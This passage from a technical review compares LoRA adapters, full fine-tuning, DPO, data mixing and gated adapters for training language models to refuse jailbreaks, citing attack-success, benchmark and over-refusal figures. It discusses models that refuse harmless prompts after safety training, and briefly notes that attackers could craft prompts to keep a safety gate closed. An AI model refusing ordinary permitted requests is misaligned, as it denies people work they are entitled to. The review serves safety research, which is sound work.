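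The near-zero attack success of full fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because a model that refuses most requests will also resist most jailbreaks. After full fine-tuning on refusals alone, Llama scored 9% on MMLU and Mistral 6%, though guessing among the four options should give about 25%. Forgetting facts can't easily push a score that far below guessing. Mou and colleagues read some of the answers and found that these models frequently refused harmless instructions, and the study's scoring gives credit only if an answer begins with the correct option. Mistral could still write programs, as its HumanEval score only fell from 40.2% to 39.0%. Much of the apparent loss of knowledge was probably the models declining to answer.

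The training data contained no harmless requests, so a model could have lowered its loss by refusing everything. Full fine-tuning moved Llama and Mistral a long way towards doing that. Models trained with adapters on the same data still answered nearly as many MMLU questions correctly as before. They may not do as well on XSTest, because a question about killing a Python process looks much more like a jailbreak than a history question does.

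The adapter itself most clearly reduced capability in Mistral, where MMLU fell by 3.5 points and the conversation score fell from 6.55 to 6.20. Mistral's mathematics score rose, but from a very low start. Mistral was also the least safe of these models before training, so it most resembles a model whose refusals have collapsed. One model is too few to establish a rule, but its losses are a reason for caution in applying the Qwen and Llama results to such models. Qwen and Llama needed only to extend their existing refusals to disguised requests, which may take a smaller change than restoring lost refusals. Xue and Mirzasoleiman provide more relevant evidence on repair, but they published fewer numbers. Mou and colleagues did not test reasoning models and leave them for future work.

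### Is ordinary data an alternative to an adapter?

Developers often try to protect a model's abilities by mixing ordinary instructions into the safety training. Mou and colleagues tested how well this works when training can change every weight. They combined the jailbreak examples with one of three general datasets and trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each combination. The models trained with LIMA, a small set of carefully chosen examples, gained the most safety but also lost the most general ability. Those trained with OpenOrca lost the least ability, though their safety improved less than with LIMA.

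The proportion of safety data may explain this better than the quality of the datasets. Mou and colleagues used all 1,030 examples in LIMA but 10,000 from each of the other two sets, so the LIMA mixture had a much higher proportion of safety data. In a second experiment, they varied the proportion directly by adding between 4,000 and 20,000 OpenOrca examples to 4,000 jailbreak examples. Adding more OpenOrca examples reduced the damage to capability, but it also made the improvement in safety smaller.

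In the table's mixed-data rows, adding 12,000 ordinary examples to Qwen's training data raised attack success from 0.05% to 16.25% and recovered only one point in mathematics. The adapter was safer than this mixed run and scored higher on every utility test, including HumanEval. For the other models, the adapter was always safer, but the mixed run scored higher on some utility tests. Llama's mixed run scored 63.4 on MMLU, compared with 54.5 for the original model. The extra examples may have taught Llama to begin its answers with the chosen option, as the scoring requires.

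OpenOrca may also be a poor choice for preserving a model's abilities. GPT-4 wrote the answers that Mou and colleagues used, and several of the studies of reasoning models found that training on another model's text reduces accuracy. Mixing in Qwen's own answers to ordinary questions might have preserved more of its mathematical ability. Mou and colleagues also didn't train an adapter on mixed data, so their results don't show whether adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the obvious way to limit over-refusal, would work for an adapter.

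### Why preference training repaired less

Mou and colleagues repeated the comparison with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that doesn't need a second model to score answers. Each training example has a prompt x, a safe answer y₊ and an unsafe answer y₋. The loss is

L = −log σ(β [log(π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x))]),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, β is a positive constant and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the safe answer over the unsafe one more strongly than the original did.

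The table compares attack success rates on WildJailbreak after training on safety data alone.

| Model | Before | Refusal training, full | Refusal training, LoRA | DPO, full | DPO, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.05% | 0.05% | 7.80% | 15.95% | 29.40% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.30% | 0.05% | 0.45% | 6.45% | 11.15% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.70% | 0.00% | 7.15% | 0.05% | 40.00% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 29.55% | 0.10% | 6.10% | 12.05% | 17.40% |

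An adapter trained with DPO was the least effective combination for all four models, but it reduced capability very little. Qwen2.5-7B's scores changed by no more than about half a point on any utility test, and Mistral's conversation score stayed almost unchanged at 6.53. Most developers would probably still prefer the adapter with refusal training, which cut Qwen's attack success to about a quarter of the DPO figure and lowered its mathematics score by around one point.

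Mou and colleagues attribute DPO's weaker effect to how little it changed the model. DPO moved the weights less than refusal training did, and it also moved the model's internal states less on 400 harmless and jailbreak prompts. This describes what happened more than it explains it, but the reason may lie in the loss function. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two given answers. Once that gap is wide, σ is close to 1 and the gradient almost vanishes, so the weights barely change even if the model would still write some other harmful answer to the same prompt. Refusal training keeps raising the probability of the refusal itself.

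Short training is another possible explanation. The full DPO runs lasted one epoch, while the full refusal runs lasted three. If the adapters followed the same schedule, those trained with DPO saw each example only once. This would most affect an adapter that learns slowly, which fits the results. A longer DPO run would help distinguish between the two explanations.

DPO can damage a model's capabilities when it updates every weight. Full DPO on safety data alone reduced Mistral's conversation score from 6.55 to 2.04 and its MMLU score to almost zero. HumanEval also fell, from 40.2% to 21.7%, which didn't happen with refusal training, so this model seems to have become less capable as well as less willing to answer. Training only the adapter prevented the collapse but also most of the improvement in safety, and 40% of the jailbreaks still worked.

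### Repairing the same model several times

Safety training usually takes more than one round because testers keep finding new jailbreaks for developers to train the model on, and small losses in each round could add up. To simulate this, Mou and colleagues divided the 15 attack types in their training data into three groups and added one group per round. They used refusal training for the adapters and compared them with full fine-tuning by DPO.

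| Model | Method | WildJailbreak at start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MMLU, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Full DPO | 40.05% | 33.45% | 22.90% | 21.35% | 70.4 → 69.8 |
| | LoRA refusal training | 40.05% | 32.55% | 21.70% | 14.55% | 70.4 → 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Full DPO | 18.30% | 12.30% | 10.70% | 8.65% | 54.5 → 44.7 |
| | LoRA refusal training | 18.30% | 10.80% | 5.75% | 1.50% | 54.5 → 53.7 |

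The adapters made both models safer in every round and reduced their capabilities only slightly. Full DPO reduced Qwen's capabilities just as little, so the adapter's only advantage for Qwen was in safety. Llama lost nearly ten points on MMLU with full DPO, most of them in the last round. The adapter avoided that loss, but Llama's conversation score fell from 7.43 to 7.16, slightly below the 7.28 it reached with full DPO. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the score would keep falling.

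This experiment provides weaker evidence about adapters than the one-round comparison, because the two methods differ in their training objective as well as in which weights they update. DPO was already weaker than refusal training in a single round. Comparing the adapter in each round with refusal training that updates all the weights would have isolated the adapter's effect.

Patching in rounds also restored less safety than training on all the attacks together. After three rounds of adapter training, Qwen complied with 14.55% of WildJailbreak prompts, compared with 7.80% after training on all the attacks at once. Llama complied with 1.50% and 0.45%, respectively. The final mathematics and MMLU scores were nearly the same either way. If a developer still has the earlier examples, training a fresh adapter on the whole collection may therefore work better than adding another patch. Mou and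 colleagues acknowledge that both schedules used a fixed list of attacks, whereas real attackers can study the latest version of a model and write new jailbreaks for it.

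## Which ranks, layers and models make the adapter work or fail?

A rank-1 adapter on the feed-forward layers was enough to restore refusals in one 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, and adapting only the middle third of its layers worked nearly as well. There is little evidence that the same settings suit other models. An adapter gave poor results on a small chat model, and in two studies from 2026 an ordinary adapter did worse than a method that applies its safety training selectively. *NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a rival method, calls LoRA's safety gains inconsistent and sensitive to design choices.

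### Rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that raising the adapter's rank did not improve the trade-off between safety and reasoning. They compared the Pareto frontiers of checkpoints at each rank, using the 14B DeepSeek model from their main comparison with adapters on all the feed-forward layers. Rank 1 had the best frontier when they measured reasoning with AIME, and one of the best with GPQA.

Mou and colleagues, who trained chat models to resist jailbreaks, found that rank had only a slight effect. Very large ranks improved safety less, and very small ones reduced general ability somewhat more. Their best rank for Qwen2.5-14B was 16, and they concluded that larger models need higher ranks.

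The two groups disagree about small ranks, but their experiments differ too much for the results to contradict each other. The training data might explain the difference. DirectRefusal trains the model to give one stock reaction to plain requests, while Mou and colleagues' jailbreaks and varied answers may take more directions to learn. Xue and Mirzasoleiman could also pick the best checkpoint from each run, whereas Mou and colleagues seem to have compared adapters from the end of training. Model size can't explain the difference, since both 14B models have the same architecture.

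The adapter's scaling may also matter. Both groups report α = 16 and a single learning rate for their adapters. If they kept these fixed, the factor α/r fell from 16 at rank 1 to 1 at rank 16. A high-rank adapter may then have changed the model less in the same number of steps, which would produce the lower safety at large ranks and greater damage at small ranks that Mou and colleagues describe. However, the additional directions could make up for the smaller factor. Comparing ranks at equal sizes of weight change would test this explanation.

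Adapters seem to use all the rank they are given. Mou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B at ranks 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20, and each time the number of directions with a non-negligible effect equalled the rank. If refusal needs fewer directions than that, the extra ones still change the model. In Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theory, this excess rank damages other abilities.

An experiment on a different task suggests that much higher ranks can substantially reduce capability. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) used adapters to instil beliefs in Qwen3-14B. With one of its two methods, raising the rank from 64 to 256 increased the drop in GPQA score from 3.3 to 7.3 points and the drop on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 2.0 to 7.0 points. Refusal training has no obvious need for such high ranks, so a developer who chooses one as a precaution may make the model less capable without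 any benefit.

### Which matrices to adapt

Besides attention, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared rank-1 adapters on both parts with rank-1 adapters on the feed-forward part alone, but didn't test attention alone. The frontiers were similar, so adapting attention as well helped little.

They then adapted one feed-forward matrix at a time. In the Qwen architecture there are three, and they turn an input x into

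F(x) = W_down (s(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x).

The up-projection W_up computes a value for each neuron. The gate projection W_gate, passed through the function s, controls how much of that value gets through. The down-projection W_down combines the results into the layer's output. Adapting only the up-projection worked about as well as adapting all three matrices, and better on the two programming tests. Adapting only the down-projection was clearly worse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman say in their introduction that adapting only the gate projection was worse too, but they don't mention it when they discuss the experiment.

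These differences likely come from what a rank-1 adapter can do on each matrix, since it has the same number of parameters on all three. On the down-projection, it can only move the layer's output along one fixed direction. On the up-projection, its change passes through the gate, whose active neurons depend on the input, so the same adapter can move the output in different directions for different inputs. This doesn't explain why the gate projection would do worse, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman leave the question open.

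Their preference for the feed-forward layers agrees with more general findings. Thinking Machines found that adapters on attention alone learn less well than adapters that include the feed-forward layers, even when the attention-only adapters have a higher rank to match the number of parameters. The *ThinkSafe* adapters changed only attention matrices and were trained at a low learning rate, and both choices may have contributed to the weak safety gains of some of them.

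### Which layers to adapt

Xue and Mirzasoleiman put rank-1 adapters on the up-projections of 16 of the 14B model's 48 layers at a time, using layers 5 to 20, 17 to 32, or 25 to 40. The middle group gave the best trade-off. It did as well as adapting all 48 layers on AIME and GPQA, and slightly worse on the programming tests. The early and late groups were noticeably worse.

The experiment locates the useful layers only roughly, because the middle group shares four layers with the early group and eight with the late one, and no group includes the last eight layers. All the tests of rank, matrix and layer used the same 14B model and refusal data. The gaps between the better settings are small, so the finding that the down-projection and the outer layers do worse is more reliable than the exact order of the good settings.

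Adapters in the middle layers can work even if refusal is not stored there. Lee, Lee and colleagues restored refusals in six damaged models by copying in the original model's internal state at a particular depth (*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, October 2026). When they froze every layer up to that depth and repeated the harmful training, the training removed the refusals again by changing later layers. The middle layers can therefore be a good place for a small repair, but they may not be the only place where refusals can be lost.

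### Small chat models

In the one clear failure that Xue and Mirzasoleiman report, the adapter no longer offered a good compromise between safety and utility when they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without reasoning training, to refuse harmful requests. They measured utility with three short language tests: COPA (choosing a likely cause or effect), MultiRC (answering questions about a passage) and CB (judging whether a text supports a claim). They attribute the failure to instruction following being a simpler ability than reasoning and therefore easier to disturb.

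The experiment can't show whether the model's size or its type caused the failure, because the failed model differed from the successful ones in both. It has 1.5 billion parameters, while they have 7 to 14 billion, and the tests of utility were different too. Mou and colleagues' adapters worked well on larger chat models, so being a chat model isn't enough to make an adapter fail, and small size is the more plausible cause. In the *ThinkSafe* experiments with DirectRefusal, Qwen3-0.6B also lost reasoning accuracy, while Qwen3-8B did not. Training small and large versions of both a reasoning model and a chat model with the same settings would separate the two explanations.

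### Adapters on models that already refuse

Larger models can also lose ability through an adapter. *Safin-1* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes two models with 4 and 35 billion parameters, built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5. Both already refused most harmful requests, so the experiment tested additional safety training rather than restoring lost refusals.

The Safin team tested an alternative to LoRA that they call a Safety State. Many of the models' layers keep a running summary of the text so far and save copies of it at intervals. For each new token, a router selects which saved copies to use, if any. The Safety State is an additional set of learned summaries that the router can select or skip, while all the model's original weights stay frozen. The team compared it with a rank-8 adapter that was active on every token and trained on the same data for the same number of steps.

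The data consisted of 1,000 harmful requests from STAR-1 with safe answers and 915 harmless requests with helpful ones. The team used each request three times, with a different amount of harmless conversation before it each time. The table shows the results in per cent. Attack success is an average over five tests, and the AIME 2025 score is an average over 64 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Measure | Before | Rank-8 adapter | Safety State |
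|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Attack success | 6.65 | 5.33 | 3.84 |
| | XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 8.60 | 13.60 | 9.00 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 67.55 | 65.55 | 66.49 |
| | AIME 2025 | 63.59 | 60.42 | 60.99 |
| | MBPP | 65.40 | 62.80 | 64.40 |
| 35B | Attack success | 5.89 | 3.04 | 2.81 |
| | XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 17.60 | 27.60 | 19.60 |
| | MMLU-Pro | 75.98 | 74.92 | 72.61 |
| | AIME 2025 | 80.10 | 72.61 | 74.21 |
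| | MBPP | 78.60 | 76.80 | 74.40 |

The adapter lowered MMLU-Pro scores by two points in the smaller model and one point in the larger. It lowered competition mathematics scores more, particularly in the 35B model, which lost 7.5 points on AIME 2025. The Safety State lowered that model's AIME score by nearly six points. Across the study's four capability tests, the 35B model averaged slightly higher with the adapter (79.4%) than with the Safety State (78.6%).

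The adapter's main weakness was over-refusal. It raised refusals of harmless XSTest prompts by 5 points in the 4B model and by 10 points in the 35B model, although nearly half of the training requests were harmless. Adding harmless requests to the data therefore doesn't reliably prevent over-refusal. The adapter reduced attack success by only 1.3 and 2.9 points, because it was already low. A developer whose model already refuses well may find that the increase in over-refusal outweighs the small gain in safety.

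The team tried only one adapter configuration at each model size, with adapters on the feed-forward layers in the 4B model but not in the 35B model. A lower rank or a shorter run might have done less harm. The team also didn't run full fine-tuning for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether updating every weight would have been worse.

### Switching the adapter on only when needed

An ordinary adapter is active for every request, including harmless ones. In *CLEAR* (2026), the researchers instead let a small network, called a gate, decide how strongly to apply the adapter to each prompt. It works in four steps:

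1. The frozen model reads the prompt with the adapter switched off.
2. The system averages the model's internal states at three middle and later layers into one list of numbers.
3. The gate turns this list into a score g between 0 and 1, where a higher score means a greater suspicion of harm.
4. The model reads the prompt again and writes its answer with the adapter at strength g.

In every matrix that has an adapter, the model then computes

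h′ = (W + g ΔW) h,

where h is the input to the matrix and ΔW is the adapter's change. At g = 0 the model behaves exactly as it did before the safety training. At g = 1 it applies the whole adapter, and at g = 0.3 it applies 30% of the change. The score stays the same for the entire answer.

The researchers trained the gate and the adapter together on about 262,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, roughly half of them harmful. The gate learns to give harmful prompts high scores and harmless ones low scores, with extra weight on jailbreaks and on harmless prompts that resemble them. A second loss compares pairs of prompts. For a harmful prompt with score gᵤ and a harmless one with score gₛ, it is

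max(0, m − (gᵤ − gₛ)),

where m is the gap that the gate should reach. With m = 0.7, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 produce no loss, while 0.6 and 0.4 produce a loss of 0.5. The adapter itself learns only from harmful prompts with safe answers, because the gate is supposed to keep it away from everything else.

The table compares the gated adapter with full fine-tuning and with an ordinary rank-8 adapter on the same attention matrices. Each figure is the median percentage from three runs.

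| Model | Training | HarmBench attack success | XSTest, harmful refused | XSTest, harmless refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 32.25 | 88.5 | 2.8 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 2.00 | 94.0 | 10.8 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| | Adapter, always on | 0.00 | 82.5 | 6.4 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| | Adapter, gated | 0.50 | 92.5 | 4.8 | 73.46 | 63.62 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 9.50 | 48.5 | 4.8 | 46.47 | 56.68 |
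| | Full fine-tuning | 0.00 | 90.0 | 5.2 | 38.06 | 55.48 |
| | Adapter, always on | 1.00 | 88.5 | 4.4 | 38.21 | 54.52 |
| | Adapter, gated | 0.00 | 96.0 | 9.6 | 41.62 | 55.40 |

On Llama, the gated adapter cut attack success from 32.3% to 0.5%. Its GSM8K score was 6.7 points higher than the always-on adapter's and 7.1 points higher than full fine-tuning's. It was still 1.6 points below the original model's. On Gemma, the gated adapter scored about 3.5 points higher than either alternative.

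The ordinary adapter lost about eight points on GSM8K in both models, the same as full fine-tuning, whereas Mou and colleagues' adapters usually lost much less mathematical ability than full fine-tuning did. The difference is probably because the CLEAR researchers used about 65 times as many examples as Mou and colleagues and a learning rate 30 times as high. Restricting an update to low rank evidently doesn't prevent capability loss when training is long and the learning rate is high.

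This also makes it harder to tell how much the gate contributed. The gated adapter was trained only on harmful prompts, with a penalty on large weight changes that the ordinary adapter seems to have lacked. Removing the penalty lowered Gemma's GSM8K score from 41.6% to 40.3%, so the penalty accounts for part of the gain. The cleanest test would be to fix g at 1 for every prompt in the finished gated adapter, but the researchers don't report doing this.

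They also trained gated adapters on four Qwen2.5 chat models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. HarmBench attack success fell to 2% or less in all four, and GSM8K scores changed by about one point at most. Attack success on the 1.5B model fell from 6.25% to 0.25%, while its GSM8K score went from 51.4% to 51.7%. This shows that a small chat model can gain safety from an adapter without losing mathematical ability, which is evidence against explaining Xue and Mirzasoleiman's failure by model size alone. However, the 1.5B model was unusually cautious to begin with, and refused almost half of the harmless XSTest prompts both before and after training.

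### When the gate is wrong

If the gate gives a harmless prompt a high score, the model answers with an adapter trained only on harmful ones, which probably leads to a needless refusal or a worse answer. With the gated adapter, Gemma's refusals of harmless XSTest prompts rose from 4.8% to 9.6%, compared with 4.4% for the adapter that was always on. The true figures may be higher, because the test only counted refusals that opened with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry".

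Ordinary questions can also open the gate and make the adapter partly active. If g were zero for them, the model would score the same as the original. But Llama lost three points on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, slightly more than with either of the other methods, and Gemma lost nearly five on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics.

The adapter's results depend heavily on its gate. Letting the gate read one of Gemma's layers instead of three lowered the GSM8K score to 34.4%, below that of the always-on adapter. Training it without the pair loss or the extra weight on confusing prompts raised refusals of harmless prompts to 14.4% and attack success to 3.25%. Gates also work better in larger models. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, the 0.5B Qwen model's gate scored the harmful one higher 78% of the time, compared with 96% for the 7B model's gate.

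The opposite mistake is giving a harmful prompt a low score, which sends it to a model close to the original. This danger is limited for the Llama model in this experiment, because the original already resisted two-thirds of the HarmBench prompts. It would be much greater in a safety repair, because the frozen model has lost its refusals and would probably give a harmful answer. An attacker could write prompts to keep the score low. The researchers tested attacks that alter the model's internal state directly, but report no tests of prompts written to fool the gate.

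Never switching the adapter off completely can limit such misses. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) adds a small constant ε to the gate's score g, so that the adapter has strength g + ε. This keeps some protection against harmful prompts that the gate scores too low, but harmless prompts no longer get exactly the original model's answers.

Another approach is to keep deciding whether to use the adapter while the model is writing. The gate in *SafeRI* (2026), a method for models that handle images and text, checks the model's internal state before each token. If it detects that the answer is about to become unsafe, it switches the adapter on for the next several tokens. This could catch a request that looked harmless at first, whereas CLEAR's gate decides only once.

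All gates of this kind depend on internal states that later training can shift. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026), researchers trained adapters on a model and left an existing harm detector unchanged. The detector's error was 5 to 7 times as high after training on safety data as after training on general instructions. It was highest after only 25 training steps, so even a brief update can disrupt such a detector. CLEAR prevents its own adapter from causing this problem by computing the score while the adapter is off. But if a developer later fine-tunes the underlying model for another task, the gate may need retraining.

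## Is low rank the reason that other abilities survive?

Low rank may be part of the reason, but no experiment has separated it from the other differences between an adapter and full fine-tuning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman propose that a model needs to change only a few directions to learn refusal, and that full fine-tuning disturbs reasoning because it changes many more. Mou and colleagues add that the adapter's changes are nearly orthogonal (at right angles) to the directions the model already uses. The mathematics behind the first proposal depends on assumptions that real models are unlikely to meet, and random directions would be almost as orthogonal as the adapter's. Some of the adapter's advantage may also come from the learning rate.

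### Few directions or many

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into pieces that work separately. Each piece measures how far an input points along one direction, multiplies the result by a strength σ (its singular value) and sends it out along another direction. The rank is the number of pieces with a non-zero strength. The stable rank gives less weight to the weak ones:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₃² + …) / σ₁²,

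where σ₁ is the largest strength. A matrix with 100 equally strong pieces has a stable rank of 100. If one piece has strength 1 and the other 99 have strength 0.1, the rank is still 100 but the stable rank is only about 2.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman fully fine-tuned the 14B DeepSeek model on refusals and found that the change in its weight matrices had a stable rank between about 40 and 100 in most layers. A rank-1 adapter's change has a stable rank of 1, yet rank-1 adapters restored refusals in the same model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also cite earlier work in which one or a few directions in a model's internal state controlled refusal. They conjecture that full fine-tuning makes many changes that aren't needed for refusal, and that these changes interfere with reasoning.

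The stable ranks show that full fine-tuning uses many directions, but not that the extra directions harm reasoning. A more direct test would be to keep only the strongest few directions of the full update and see whether the model still refuses and regains its reasoning ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't report such a test. Their adapters also use more directions than "rank 1" suggests, because every layer has three feed-forward matrices with one direction each, which makes 144 across the 48 layers.

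### A linear model of forgetting

To explain when an adapter should work, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a much simpler system, a single matrix W that turns an input x into an output Wx. It has two tasks. The base task stands for reasoning, and its correct matrix is Θ_b. The new task stands for refusal, and its correct matrix is Θ_f.

Each task's inputs combine a signal in that task's own directions with a little random noise in all other directions. The correct output depends only on the signal. The loss is the average squared error, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has a loss of C on either task. Training starts from W = Θ_b, which is perfect for the base task, and uses only refusal data.

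The main assumption is that the signals for refusal and reasoning are orthogonal, so the refusal data contain only noise in the directions that matter for reasoning.

**Full fine-tuning erases the base task.** The refusal loss has two parts, errors on the signal and responses to the noise. Θ_b responds to directions that are pure noise in this data, so erasing it lowers the refusal loss. If training runs to convergence, W equals Θ_f. The refusal loss is then zero, and the base loss is at least C, the loss from always answering zero.

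**An adapter with too low a rank can't learn refusal.** The adapter can only add a matrix of rank r or less to Θ_b. Each unit of rank can reproduce one piece of Θ_f, and no piece is stronger than the strongest. This gives

refusal loss ≥ C (1 − r / D_f),

where D_f is the stable rank of Θ_f, which Xue and Mirzasoleiman call its intrinsic dimension. If refusal had an intrinsic dimension of 8, a rank-1 adapter would leave at least seven-eighths of the loss.

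**Spare rank damages the base task.** Suppose that Θ_f has rank r_f and the adapter's rank r is at least as large. If the refusal signal is strong enough compared with the noise, the adapter first spends r_f ranks on learning refusal. It can still lower its loss with the remaining Δ = r − r_f ranks by deleting pieces of Θ_b. It deletes the strongest ones, because they respond most to the noise. Apart from a term that vanishes as the noise shrinks,

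base loss ≤ C Δ / D_b,

where D_b is the intrinsic dimension of Θ_b.

For example, if the base task has 100 equally strong directions, an adapter with three spare ranks deletes three of them and causes a loss of 3% of C. If the base task has an intrinsic dimension of 1.2, a single direction carries 83% of its squared strength, and one spare rank can delete it. With three spare ranks the bound is 2.5C, which is higher than the loss from always answering zero, so the bound is no use as a guarantee. The table gives the bound for several cases.

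| Intrinsic dimension of the base task | 1 spare rank | 3 spare ranks | 15 spare ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% of C | 3% of C | 15% of C |
| 15.5 | 6% of C | 19% of C | 97% of C |
| 1.2 | 83% of C | no protection | no protection |

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also simulated the linear model with a refusal task of intrinsic dimension 1.2. When the base task's dimension was also 1.2, no rank gave a low loss on both tasks. At 15.5, only a narrow range of ranks did, and at 118.5, a wide range did. The simulations illustrate the theorem, but they share the theorem's assumptions, so they can't show whether language models behave this way.

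### How well does this describe a language model?

The least realistic assumption is that the inputs are orthogonal. Mathematics problems and harmful requests are both mostly ordinary language in the same chat format, so they should produce partly similar internal states. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, using 5,000 mathematics problems and 5,000 prompts from each of two harmful datasets. For every pair of datasets, the main directions of the internal states overlapped more than chance would predict. In some cases, a harmful dataset overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful dataset.

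Learning refusal can damage other abilities when their inputs overlap with those that should be refused, even if the adapter has no spare rank. Suppose that a rank-1 adapter responds to a direction a, and that the language model's internal state on a mathematics problem has a cosine of 0.3 with a (0 means a right angle and 1 means the same direction). The adapter then shifts the output 30% as far as it would for a state of equal length pointing along a. The linear model leaves out this effect.

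It also leaves out needless refusals, which account for part of the accuracy that fully fine-tuned models lose. When inputs are orthogonal, a reasoning question can get a weaker version of its usual answer but can't trigger the refusal output.

The first theorem also requires very long training. In the linear model, gradient descent corrects each direction at a rate proportional to the variance of the inputs along it. If the refusal signal is ten times as large as the noise, the model learns refusal 100 times as fast as it forgets the base task. A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that when the refusal error has shrunk to 1% of its original size, the base weights have shrunk by only about 4.5% and the base loss is about 0.2% of C. Full fine-tuning that stopped at this point would do well on both tasks, so even in the theory, forgetting comes mainly from training too long.

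Another gap is that Xue and Mirzasoleiman don't measure the intrinsic dimension of reasoning. They assume it is higher than that of instruction following, which would explain why their adapter failed on a 1.5B chat model. But in the linear model, the base task's correct matrix is the starting weight matrix, and its stable rank is easy to compute. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an average stable rank of about 66 for the matrices of a GPT-2 model, which is far smaller than the chat model and had no reasoning training. At that value, one spare rank would mean losing at most 1.5% of C. The comparison is rough, because the dimension of an ability may have little to do with the stable rank of individual matrices, but it doesn't support the idea that a simple chat model has too few dimensions to tolerate an adapter.

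The evidence on spare rank is mixed too. Xue and Mirzasoleiman got their best AIME results at rank 1, as the theorem would suggest, but Mou and colleagues saw slightly more damage at very low ranks. In experiments on GPT-2 with mathematics, programming and instruction data, Liu and colleagues found that higher ranks generally gave a better balance between learning the new task and remembering old material. The theorem predicts the opposite once the rank exceeds what the new task needs.

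### Is the adapter's change orthogonal to the old weights?

Mou and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on comparing each weight matrix with the change that training makes to it. They take the eight strongest input directions of the original matrix and the eight strongest of the change, and compute the cosine between every pair. The matrix's score is the largest of these 64 numbers. It is 0 if all the pairs are at right angles and 1 if the two sets share a direction. For each trained model, they report the matrices with the highest scores. Those scores were typically below 0.1 after adapter training and generally above 0.4 after full fine-tuning.

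They conclude that the adapter puts safety into a nearly orthogonal subspace, where it can't interfere with existing abilities. If the original weights and the adapter's change responded to orthogonal sets of inputs, neither would affect the other. But the derivation uses all the input directions of the original matrix, while the measurement uses only eight, which may account for a small part of the matrix's effect. In a matrix with a stable rank of 66, for instance, the top eight directions account for at most 12% of the total squared strength. And if a matrix responds to every input direction, no change can be orthogonal to all of them.

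Low scores are also what chance would produce. Most of the matrices in Qwen2.5-7B take inputs of 3,584 numbers. A calculation made here for comparison gives these values for random directions in a space of that size:

| Quantity | Value for random directions |
|---|---|
| Typical size of one cosine | 0.017 |
| Largest of 64 cosines in one matrix | about 0.04 |
| Largest in the whole model (168 matrices of this width) | about 0.07 |

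A score just under 0.1 is therefore close to what an adapter would get if its input directions were unrelated to the original weights. This may be roughly what happens, because the input directions of the product BA come entirely from A, which starts with random entries. In the standard set-up described by Thinking Machines, these entries range up to about 0.017 for a matrix of this width, and each training step moves an entry by roughly the learning rate. At Mou and colleagues' rate of 10⁻⁵, three passes through 4,000 examples in batches of 16 would move an entry by less than 0.008, even if every step went in the same direction. Much of A's random starting direction could survive training.

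Training does seem to matter somewhat. Mou and colleagues also trained one adapter on 4,000 finance examples and another on 4,000 programming examples, using Llama-3.1-8B. Both scored higher than the safety adapter and did more damage to general abilities. If all the adapters started from the same kind of random matrix, the initial randomness can't explain that difference. Refusal training may need less change along the model's main directions, though three adapters on one model are weak evidence.

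The score of 0.4 for full fine-tuning is harder to explain by chance, and it supports a weaker version of the argument. Full fine-tuning builds its changes from the internal states that the training prompts produce. Many of those states probably share large components with the states from ordinary prompts, so the changes would affect ordinary prompts too. An adapter that starts from random input directions may mostly miss these shared components.

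Mou and colleagues' measurements of internal states fit this account. Adapters shifted the states less than full fine-tuning did on harmless prompts, and more on jailbreaks. But adapters changed the weights more in most layers, as measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights). So they didn't preserve abilities simply by leaving the weights closer to their old values.

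Low rank alone doesn't explain the smaller shifts either. For inputs that point in random directions, the average squared change in a matrix's output depends only on the Frobenius norm of the weight change, not on its rank. An adapter with a larger norm than the full fine-tuning update would therefore change the outputs for such inputs more. It can change the outputs for harmless prompts less only if their internal states lie mostly outside the adapter's input directions.

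An adapter's starting point can affect how much a model forgets, even when the rank stays the same. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with several variants, including PiSSA, which starts from the strongest components of the original weight matrix instead of random directions. PiSSA often caused more forgetting than ordinary LoRA, including at the same learning rate. None of the tasks was refusal training, but the result suggests that the choice of directions deserves at least as much attention as the rank.

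### What happens when researchers force orthogonality

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also measured overlap in the 14B model, and found a much less striking difference than Mou and colleagues did. They compared full fine-tuning with rank-4 adapters on all the attention and feed-forward matrices. They used two kinds of measure, and applied each to both the directions a matrix reads from and the directions it writes to. One compares the change with the whole original matrix, and the other gives the share of the change that lies in the original's top 16 directions. The adapters had less overlap for most types of matrix, but the reduction was sometimes small and there were a few exceptions.

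They then tried to reduce the overlap further. Adding a penalty for overlap to the training loss didn't produce a clear improvement, and changing the strength of the penalty made no significant difference. Their other method works on the finished adapter, and removes the part of its change that lies in the top 64 directions of the original matrix:

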